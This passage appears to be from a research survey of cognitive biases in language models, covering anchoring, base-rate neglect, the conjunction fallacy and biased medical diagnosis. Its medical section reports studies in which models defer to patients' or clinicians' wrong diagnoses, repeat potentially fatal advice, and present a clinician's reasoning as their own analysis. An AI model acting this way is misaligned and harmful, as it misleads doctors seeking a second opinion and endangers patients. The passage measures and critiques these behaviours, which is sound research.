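- **The effect of the anchor** was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the nine probabilities. If an anchor lowers one option from 60% to 40% and raises another from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.2.

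Across the six models, an increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a 0.037 decrease in the anchor's effect. Once the analysis accounted for confidence, error was not reliably related to anchoring. Both findings held when Owusu and Feldman repeated the analysis with 99 questions. Confidence predicted anchoring more consistently in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the purely pretrained ones. When they analysed each model separately, error was related to anchoring in one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

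The link between confidence and resistance to anchoring may be partly arithmetic. Suppose an anchor divides the odds in favour of a model's preferred answer by 2.7. If the model initially gave that answer a 50% probability, the anchor lowers it to 27%, a drop of 23 points. If the model started at 95%, the anchor lowers it to 88%, a drop of only 7 points. A confident model could therefore be just as sensitive to the anchor internally and still change its answer less, though this distinction doesn't matter to someone who only needs a stable answer.

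The distance also counts movement in any direction. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the average answer on 78% to 86% of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 50% to 64%. Much of the measured effect of low anchors was therefore not anchoring in the usual sense. High anchors also had the larger effect overall.

These results make a low anchoring index harder to interpret. A model that is confidently wrong may resist an anchor as strongly as one that knows the answer, so resistance is weak evidence of accuracy. Measuring a model's confidence on each question before adding the anchor would be more useful than checking only whether it knows the answer.

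### Tracing the effect from prompt to answer

Three methods are meant to show how an anchor affects an answer. One removes parts of the prompt, and the other two examine the model's internal activity.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, divided each prompt into four fields: a scene (such as a wheel stopping), a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. He ran all 16 combinations of these fields and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution, called a Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination of the other fields. The related and better-known Shapley value gives more weight to the cases where the anchor is added to an empty prompt or to all three other fields. With four fields, these two cases make up half the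 weight in a Shapley value and a quarter in a Banzhaf value.

The six models were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical gap between their estimates was 7.17 percentage points (an index of 0.13), compared with 20 points (an index of 0.36) in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The anchor's contribution often did not match the models' behaviour. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's average contribution.

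The method may help explain this mismatch. Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 possible answers, so the average measures whether the anchor made percentages in general more probable, not whether it favoured high ones. Removing a field also leaves odd text, such as a sentence about a wheel landing with the number missing. The method attributes influence to a part of the prompt and can't locate the effect within the model.

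Activation patching does look inside. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Huang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three steps:

1. They ran the full prompt and saved the activations.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the important words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. This changed the model's answer.
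3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activations for one word at one layer. The closer the answer came to the original, the more that word mattered at that layer.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the layers before the middle of the network, and usually less than the subject of the question did. The model's reply to the higher-or-lower question had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, early in processing. But they examined only ten questions in one model, and their measure counted anything that restored the original answer, whether or not it involved a pull towards the anchor.

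Attribution patching is a faster approximation of restoring activations one at a time. Researchers compare a run with the anchor to one without it, then multiply each difference in activation by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the answer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used this method on 100 multiple-choice questions. Their control prompt replaced the slot-machine number with a string of Xs of the same length. They measured the model's preference for the correct option over the option that matched the anchor, which tests anchoring more directly than a general change in the answer does.

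The researchers scored the network's individual components and the connections between them. To check the scores, they kept the highest-ranked parts as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with activity from the anchored run. If the ranking was good, a few parts would be enough to restore the model's original preference. On a scale where 1 is best, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while no ranking of components scored above 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend more on how information travels between components than on a few biased components. Connections are also smaller units than components, so it is easier to select only the relevant ones.

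Where the most important connections started depended on the model. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they started in the earlier layers, which agrees with the activation patching results. In two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they started in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not always an early-layer effect.

About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections for high anchors were also in the top 5% for low anchors, and connections selected for one type of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Connections transferred less reliably between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B restored 92% of its original preference, but the set chosen from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. A fix that targets particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

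### Does reading in sequence make anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that no amount of training can remove anchoring from a standard language model. Such a model processes each word using only the words before it, so a number that comes before a question can affect how the model processes the question. Their theorem is:

I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the anchor, q is the question, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the anchor helps predict the estimate. In the proof, the model draws on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, and at least one layer gives the anchor some weight. The model's internal state at the question therefore contains a contribution from the anchor. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the answer must also contain information about the anchor.

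The last step does not follow, because later layers can discard information that earlier layers picked up, just as a program can read a number and then multiply it by zero. Training could in principle teach a model to discard irrelevant numbers in this way.

Even if the theorem held, it would not establish anchoring. Wu and colleagues define anchoring bias as an estimate that rises with the anchor, but the theorem covers any dependence of the answer on the anchor. If a model gives the right answer 90.0% of the time after one anchor and 90.1% after another, the mutual information is above zero, but the effect is too small to notice. The mutual information could also be above zero because an anchor made the answers more varied without moving them towards it.

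Wu and colleagues give a rough minimum for the size of the effect, estimating that in a typical 32-layer model the answer carries at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That can't be right for an experiment with one high and one low anchor, because an answer can carry at most 0.69 nats about which of two equally likely anchors the model saw.

The proof also depends little on the model reading in sequence. It requires only that the model attends to the anchor while processing the question, which a model that read the whole prompt at once would also do. A separate theorem shows that removing order effects exactly, by averaging over every arrangement of the input, takes a number of runs that grows too quickly to be practical. But this averaging would not remove the anchor's influence, because the anchor is present in every arrangement.

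Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 estimation questions adapted from research on people. They report anchoring rates for six of the models, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Large to 51.2% for Llama-3-70B. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came earlier in the prompt. These results show that anchoring was common in that generation of models, but it may still be avoidable.

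Other results count against that claim. In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), which tested models on a pricing decision, the anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. Every other model gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. In Jhang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, although it also reads in sequence. The theorem might still hold if the anchor changed these models' probabilities by a tiny amount, but then it would not explain why other models anchor so strongly.

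A model that shows no anchoring in one test may still show it in another. The anchoring index for gpt-oss-120b rose fivefold when Jhang asked for five estimates instead of one. In 2026, Kraishan found human-like anchoring in a different kind of test, in which models made business decisions with no correct answer to recall.

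## Neglect of base rates and other probability errors

Base-rate neglect is easier to score than anchoring because Bayes' rule gives the correct answer when a problem states both the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence. In tests from late 2026, even a small model calculated that answer almost perfectly when the numbers were in a table, but it missed by about 30 percentage points on average when they were in a story.

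### The slope test

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The rule then needs one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it. A positive result from a test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the base rate is 1%, a positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by 9, from 1:99 to 9:99, or 1:11. This is a one-in-twelve chance, the same as in the earlier worked example.

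Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

ln(odds of the answer) = ln(odds of the base rate) + ln(likelihood ratio)

If only the base rate changes, the last term stays the same, so the log-odds of the answer should rise one for one with the log-odds of the base rate. Plotted against each other, they form a straight line with a slope of 1. Someone who ignores the base rate gives the same answer every time, for a slope of 0. Tversky and Kahneman's participants came close to a slope of 0, giving nearly the same answers whether the pool had 70 engineers or 30.

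Suppose a model answers 60% when the base rate is 1% and 80% when it is 30%.

- The log-odds of the answers are 0.405 and 1.386, a rise of 0.981.
- The log-odds of the base rates are −4.595 and −0.847, a rise of 3.748.
- The slope is 0.981 ÷ 3.748 = 0.26.

The model gives the base rate about a quarter of the weight it should. The correct answers for the test above are 8.3% and 79.4%, so the model's second answer is almost exactly right, and a researcher who asked only the second question would have missed the base-rate neglect.

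A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model can use the base rate properly and still mishandle the test result. Here are four ways of answering the same problem at three base rates:

| Way of answering | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply Bayes' rule | 8.3% | 50.0% | 79.4% | 1 | 0 points |
| Repeat the test's detection rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 44.1 points |
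| Repeat the base rate | 1% | 10% | 30% | 1 | 32.2 points |
| Count the test result twice | 45.0% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 1 | 31.5 points |

The last two rows have a perfect slope and large errors, so researchers need to report both figures.

The slope test also requires a problem with known numbers. For questions without known numbers, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's final probability with the one implied by its own earlier estimates. This checks consistency, so a model that starts from a wrong base rate can still pass.

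### Numbers in a table

Jhang applied the slope test in the November 2026 study that also measured anchoring. The main experiment used 20 new scenarios. Each scenario had two versions of its test, one with a 90% detection rate and 10% false positives and the other with 80% and 5%, for a total of 40 items. Every item appeared with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, both as probabilities and as counts out of 10,000. The prompt explained what a positive result meant and described the person as randomly chosen from the positive cases.

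These are the results for the probability version, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings:

| Model | Slope, single answer | Average error, single answer | Slope, five weighted estimates | Average error, five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.00 | 0.002 points | 1.00 | 0.000 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.002 points | 0.94 | 1.008 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1.00 | 0.002 points | 1.00 | 0.006 points |
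| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1.00 | 0.002 points | 1.00 | 0.007 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.003 points | 1.00 | 0.194 points |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1.00 | 0.022 points | 0.99 | 0.669 points |

All six configurations were essentially perfect with a single answer. They included Qwen3-8B, whose estimates had followed random numbers almost one for one in the anchoring experiment, so skill at calculating probabilities evidently doesn't protect a model from anchors.

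A test this easy can't distinguish between good models. In Jhang's preliminary check, all 48 single answers from each configuration fell within one point of the truth, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests. The near-perfect accuracy also hid any benefit from natural frequencies, which had greatly helped physicians. The slopes for the two presentations differed by no more than about 0.001.

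### Numbers in a story

In a small follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into prose and kept thinking disabled. The average error for single answers was 10.9 points for GPT-4o mini and 29.9 points for Qwen3-8B. Each figure comes from only four problems, and GPT-4o mini was not in the main experiment. Even so, the difference between 0.02 and 29.9 points for Qwen3-8B is very large.

A larger follow-up used eight stories and five models. The models answered on five different scales, including unusual ones such as 0 to 7, and Jhang converted every answer to a percentage. The average errors for single answers were:

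- 0.07 points for gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the five that reasoned before answering
- 11.1 points for Gemma 4 26B
- 15.7 points for GPT-4o mini
- 24.1 points for Nemotron 3.5 120B
- 26.3 points for Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B's single answers were off by 37.3 points even on the ordinary percentage scale, so the odd scales don't explain its errors. Across all the answer formats on that scale, 14 of its 32 answers matched the base rate, the detection rate or the false-positive rate given in the story. A model that copied one of these numbers instead of combining all three would produce this pattern, although Jhang warns that a match alone doesn't prove copying.

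Calculating a probability with Bayes' rule and recognising when the rule is needed are different skills. A table of rates looks like a textbook exercise and supplies the inputs. With a story, the model has to recognise the problem and find the inputs itself. On this reading, Qwen3-8B can apply Bayes' rule but often fails to do so without an obvious cue.

But the experiments also differed in how much room the models had for written working. The table prompt asked for the probability on the last line of the answer, so a model could calculate first. Qwen3-8B's near-exact answers suggest that it did. In a later experiment that asked for a single estimate, Qwen3-8B's replies averaged 11 tokens (words or word fragments), enough for little more than a number. When Jhang asked for arithmetic steps, its replies grew to 178 tokens. The average error on probability problems across the four models in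 that experiment fell from 5.05 points to 0.76.

Most of the difficulty may therefore have come from answering without working through the calculation, rather than from the prose. A test to separate the two causes would have to present the same problems in both forms, with the same room to calculate.

The type of working a prompt asks for also affects accuracy. One prompt asked for a starting probability, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate, each on its own line. This lowered Nemotron's average error on the eight stories from 24.1 to 16.7 points but raised GPT-4o mini's from 15.7 to 25.4. The three-line format was less reliable than a plain request for arithmetic, perhaps because it names the parts of a belief update without making the model do the multiplication.

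### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

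Researchers sometimes confuse the conjunction fallacy with base-rate neglect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) labels the Linda question "base rate neglect", and Huang and colleagues put both errors in one category of their CogBias taxonomy. Both errors can come from judging by resemblance, but a model can make one without the other. Researchers can detect a conjunction error from a model's answers alone, but they need a base rate to detect base-rate neglect.

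Jhang tested this with 20 character sketches. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a field guide and lists every bird species he sees. The models estimated the probability of an unlikely statement, such as "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck", and of the same statement joined to one that fits the sketch, such as "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club". The score is the second probability minus the first, so a positive average indicates the error. The models judged the statements either in separate conversations or together in a single prompt.

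| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 points | −3.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.1 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −1.1 points | −4.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 points | −7.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 13.0 points | −2.8 points |

Only gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B made a sizeable error on average when they saw the statements separately. The average error of 0.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting is too small to distinguish from zero. No model had a positive average when it saw the statements together. Both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B had solved the tabulated base-rate problems almost perfectly. On average, their estimates followed the conjunction rule when the prompt made the comparison visible but violated it when they saw the statements separately. A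 model with a negative average may still commit the fallacy on individual sketches.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5's probability judgements about the 2020 US presidential election with those people had made earlier. They asked GPT-5 for the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states and combinations of states. Jhang reports that GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements and people did so in 58.5%.

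GPT-5's errors were also milder. If someone gives two events probabilities of 60% and 20%, a 30% probability of both happening exceeds only the lower figure, while 70% exceeds both. People made both kinds of error, and GPT-5 made only the first. However, Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and region of 553 real participants and told it to answer as each of them, so some of its errors could be imitations of human ones.

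### Condemning someone else for using a base rate

Many people think it is unfair to apply a group's base rate to an individual member. In 2019, Jack Cao, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Mahzarin Banaji found that people used gender base rates in their own estimates but condemned someone else for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the research on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five experiments.

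The first experiment tested each model's own reasoning in 420 sessions. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before receiving further evidence, GPT-4o gave a median estimate of 73% that the man was the doctor, and Claude gave about 67%. The researchers then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models raised their estimates that this person was the doctor to close to 100%. The models also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so that the researchers could calculate the answer that each model's own figures implied.

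Three pilot experiments tested how the models judged people. In the main scenario, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" claims that the man is more likely to be a doctor. When asked for their own view, both models answered "equally likely" every time, as did 93% of people. They then rated Person X's claim as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent.

Claude and GPT-4o were just as harsh about similar claims about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while people were more lenient. When the researchers told the models they had money to share, Claude typically gave nothing to a Person X who used the base rate and 15 cents to one who said "equally likely". GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both.

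The last experiment put both tasks into one conversation, with 840 sessions for each model. The models first estimated whether a man or a woman was a pilot or a flight attendant, then answered unrelated questions, and finally rated Person X's claim about the doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median ratings were 2 from GPT-4o, 1 from Claude and 3 to 4 from people. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned reasoning they had just used. They acknowledge that a model may have assumed that Person X was prejudiced, but argue that the contradiction within a single conversation remains.

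The models' estimates suggest another defence. In at least 99% of sessions in the first experiment, they estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery must both be doctors, and "equally likely" is the correct answer. Person X is then wrong, and the low ratings for accuracy are consistent with the models' earlier answers. The 0% estimate also weakens the first experiment as a test of base-rate use, because if nurses never perform surgery, the surgeon must be the doctor, whatever the base rate.

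This defence doesn't work as well for the butchers, because people in other jobs also carve pigs, so the base rate matters. It also doesn't explain why Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time in the last experiment. The models do seem to have been biased against using base rates about gender, but the evidence that they contradicted themselves is weaker than the title suggests. Both models are also old by late 2026. If newer models share this bias, a model reviewing people's reasoning could mark a correct use of a base rate as an error.

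### Why a next-word probability is not a pre-test probability

In medicine, the pre-test probability is the chance, before a test result arrives, that a patient has a disease. It starts from the base rate and takes into account what the doctor already knows about the patient. This number is needed to apply Bayes' rule, and it seems easy to get from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one could ask whether a patient has sepsis and use the probability of "yes".

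But that number describes how the text is likely to continue, and nothing in ordinary training makes a probability of 0.2 correspond to one patient in five. It also depends on details unrelated to the patient. A model may divide its probability between "heart failure" and "CHF", which mean nearly the same thing, or favour whichever option comes first. Owusu and Feldman could use next-word probabilities to study anchoring because they wanted to know how a model's answer changed, not how often something happens in the world.

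Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to the models. They obtained probabilities both by reading off how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" and by asking it for a percentage.

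Neither next-word probabilities nor stated percentages could separate patients with a disease from those without it. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing scores 50%. The average AUROC was 49.9% for next-word probabilities and 50.9% for stated percentages. The next-word probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, even though sepsis was almost four times as common as heart failure.

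An error like this carries through to later calculations. Suppose a patient has an 11% chance of heart failure and tests positive on a test with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct probability after the test is 53%. A doctor who started from the model's estimate of 33% would arrive at 82%.

The stated percentages were also unstable. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the disease occurs. Llama3-70B's calibration error for heart failure was 77 points when the prompt left out demographic details and 1 point when it included the patient's sex. Even the 1-point error doesn't show that the model could tell who was ill, because a program that gave every patient the base rate of 11% would have no calibration error.

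Gao and colleagues got better results by training a conventional classifier on the models' internal activity. For sepsis, it performed nearly as well as a classifier trained directly on the patient data, so the models had retained useful information about the patients that their word probabilities and stated percentages did not reveal. But this method requires data from patients with known diagnoses, and a hospital that has such data can train a classifier without a language model.

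Both models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and newer ones may state better percentages. Next-word probabilities are unlikely to improve in the same way. They may be even less informative in a reasoning model, because the reasoning trace often reaches a diagnosis before the model writes "yes" or "no". The probability of that word then mostly reflects what the model has already written.

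## Biased diagnosis in medical tasks

Language models diagnose less accurately when someone in the conversation favours a wrong answer. In simulated consultations with six models from 2024, a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points. Some newer models are less swayed by such suggestions, but in tests from 2026 even these often committed to an answer too soon and favoured whichever condition came up first.

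### One misleading sentence in an exam question

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of this kind, in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They took 1,273 questions from MedQA, a standard set drawn from US medical licensing exams, and added to each a sentence that favoured a wrong answer. One question describes a 67-year-old man with arthritis, a swollen knee and pitted nails. The added sentence tells the model it believes that "most of your colleagues think that B: Arthritis mutilans is the correct answer". Six other versions of the sentence were based on the patient's own research, a similar recent case, the diagnosis doctors make most often, the model's earlier confidence, the hospital's habits or the patient's culture.

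GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points on average across the seven sentences. The sentence about colleagues lowered it by 14.0 points, and the one about its own earlier confidence by only 0.2. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9% with the sentence about colleagues. The other four models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral-8x7B, also lost accuracy. The size of the average loss is unclear, because Schmidgall and colleagues report it as 17.8% for GPT-3.5 in one place and 37.4% in another.

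Since the rest of each question stayed the same, the added sentence must have caused the errors. But we can't tell from the results which bias was at work, or whether it was a bias at all. Knowing which diagnosis doctors make most often in similar cases is close to knowing a base rate, so a good diagnostician would give it some weight. According to the sentence about the hospital, it "has been using" the wrong answer for ten years, which makes little sense if the answer is a disease. No version had a neutral extra sentence, so distraction could have caused some of the errors. The prompt also required a single letter, which left the models no room to work through the case.

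Warning the models about the bias raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points for five of the six models. GPT-4 did best after seeing one wrong and one right worked example, averaging 75.2% on the biased questions. That is higher than its score on the original questions without examples, so the examples may have improved its answers in general as well as reducing the bias.

### Three reasons for a wrong diagnosis

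Suppose a model tells a patient with a heart attack that they have acid reflux, after the patient blamed a spicy meal. The model may not know how to tell the two conditions apart. It may know, but give the patient's remark too much weight. Or it may favour the patient's view because the patient holds it, whatever the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. Each cause needs its own test:

| Cause | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
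|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model can't tell the diseases apart. | Present the case without the misleading detail. |
| Bias | An irrelevant detail changes the model's judgement, or it overlooks a relevant one. | Change only that detail, with no user who wants a particular answer. |
| Deference | The model adopts the user's view regardless of the evidence. | Compare its response to correct and incorrect opinions, or attribute the opinion to someone else. |

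BiasMedQA used the first test, but mixed bias with deference, because some of its sentences reported what a person believed and others did not.

### Patients who have already diagnosed themselves

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned the same 1,273 exam questions into conversations:

1. GPT-4o mini rated the wrong answers to each question, and the researchers chose the most tempting one.
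2. GPT-4o mini then played the patient. In the standard version, the patient gave a full and accurate account. In the biased version, the patient believed the wrong answer, emphasised whatever fitted it and played down the rest without leaving it out.
3. The model under test spoke with the patient for three rounds, then chose one of four answers.

The researchers measured how far accuracy fell between standard and biased consultations. For ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell 39.0 points, from 64.0% to 25.0%. They also measured the share of errors in biased consultations that matched the patient's belief, which was 81.0% for this model. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo therefore agreed with the patient's mistaken diagnosis in about 61% of all biased consultations. Random guessing would also score 25%, but would agree with the patient only a quarter of the time.

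Zuo and colleagues compare the share of errors that match the patient's opinion with one-third, because each question has three wrong answers. This baseline is too low because they chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's opinion, and that answer would attract more than a third of errors even if the patient offered none. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 81.0%, so high that the low baseline hardly matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest share, 46.7%, and the answer's appeal could account for much of the difference from one-third.

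They also tried dividing the work between two models. The first model held the conversation, and o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, read the transcript and made the diagnosis. The table shows accuracy with and without this arrangement, and how far it fell when the patient was biased:

| Model holding the conversation | Own diagnosis, standard | Own diagnosis, biased | Fall | o1-mini's diagnosis, standard | o1-mini's diagnosis, biased | Fall |
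|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 85.2% | 72.8% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 81.0% | 75.5% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 77.8% | 67.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 78.5% | 67.3% | 11.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 78.5% | 63.7% | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 78.3% | 65.8% | 12.5 |

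Zuo and colleagues report that the arrangement recovered 90% to 139% of the accuracy that five of the models had lost to bias. But o1-mini was also better at diagnosing patients who had no mistaken belief, so part of that recovery came from its general diagnostic skill. The arrangement was still 5.5 to 14.8 points less accurate when the patient had a mistaken belief than in its own standard consultations. This drop was larger when GPT-4o only held the conversation than when it also made the diagnosis.

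When o1-mini also held the conversation, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%, so the weak point was the transcript. A model that accepts the patient's story may ask fewer questions that could contradict it, and its replies may support it. Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards is limited to the information it contains.

The standard consultations rule out missing knowledge as the cause of the fall, but they can't separate anchoring from deference. Zuo and colleagues think both contributed. Their patients also held the same belief throughout and described it in textbook language. Real patients are often less certain, so the effect in ordinary consultations is probably smaller.

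### Doctors' opinions and relatives' remarks

A doctor's opinion is harder to classify as a misleading detail, because doctors are often right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both good and bad opinions. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, running each case 20 times. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own, then did so again after reading a clinician's reasoning. The prompt told it to do its own analysis.

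When given an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average. When given misleading reasoning, which left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often. That drop varied widely between models, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting losing none. The gain from expert reasoning is hard to interpret because a model could get it by copying the expert's list.

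Lopez and colleagues distinguish this effect, which they call content steering, from sycophancy. A sycophantic model openly agrees with the user, whereas in content steering a model presents the clinician's ideas as the result of its own analysis. A doctor who asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back without realising it.

A second experiment came closer to testing deference. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The model's diagnosis was correct in some cases and the clinician's in others.

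| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis when wrong | Switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard version | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

A model that weighed the arguments well would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B agreed almost every time, which is almost pure deference. GPT-4o even gave up a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time for one that no expert would have considered. The thinking version of Qwen3-80B had the opposite problem and rarely changed its answer, so resisting a bad opinion is not enough to show good judgement.

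Whether the clinician gave reasons also mattered. GPT-5 without reasoning was more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis if the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% when the clinician gave none. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude examined stated reasons critically but treated an unexplained diagnosis as an expert's verdict.

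Models also copied dangerous advice. Independent clinicians rated the potential harm of each misleading next step. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time on its own, but 65.1% after misleading input. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident eliminated this drop without reducing the benefit of expert input. The model evidently gave the opinion less weight when the clinician expressed doubt, which is a reasonable way to treat another person's evidence.

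Opinions from people with no medical training can also sway a model's advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the recommendation (odds ratio 11.7), usually towards less urgent care.

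An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so if 5% of recommendations would have shifted without the remark, an odds ratio of 11.7 means that 38% would shift with it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the shift as anchoring. A remark from a relative who has seen the patient is weak evidence that can reasonably tip a borderline case, but a tool that gives such remarks too much weight could lead seriously ill people to stay at home.

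The tool's more serious failure was recommending too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, which the remark probably doesn't explain. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. This suggests that the tool struggles to recognise less typical emergencies, whether or not anyone plays them down.

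### Changing the decisive findings

When no one in the prompt expresses an opinion, deference can't explain a model's wrong diagnosis. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The control case describes a patient with one disease. The trap case keeps most of the description but replaces the decisive findings, so that a competing disease becomes the correct diagnosis. A model that relies on the overall description will give both cases the same diagnosis. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one.

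The main score, the bias trap rate, covers only pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model then gave the control diagnosis for the trap case as well. These are the results for five of the 17 systems:

| Model | Control correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
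| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

Of the pairs in which GPT-5 got the control right, it repeated that diagnosis in 51.9%, found the new one in 29.1% and chose another disease in 19.1%.

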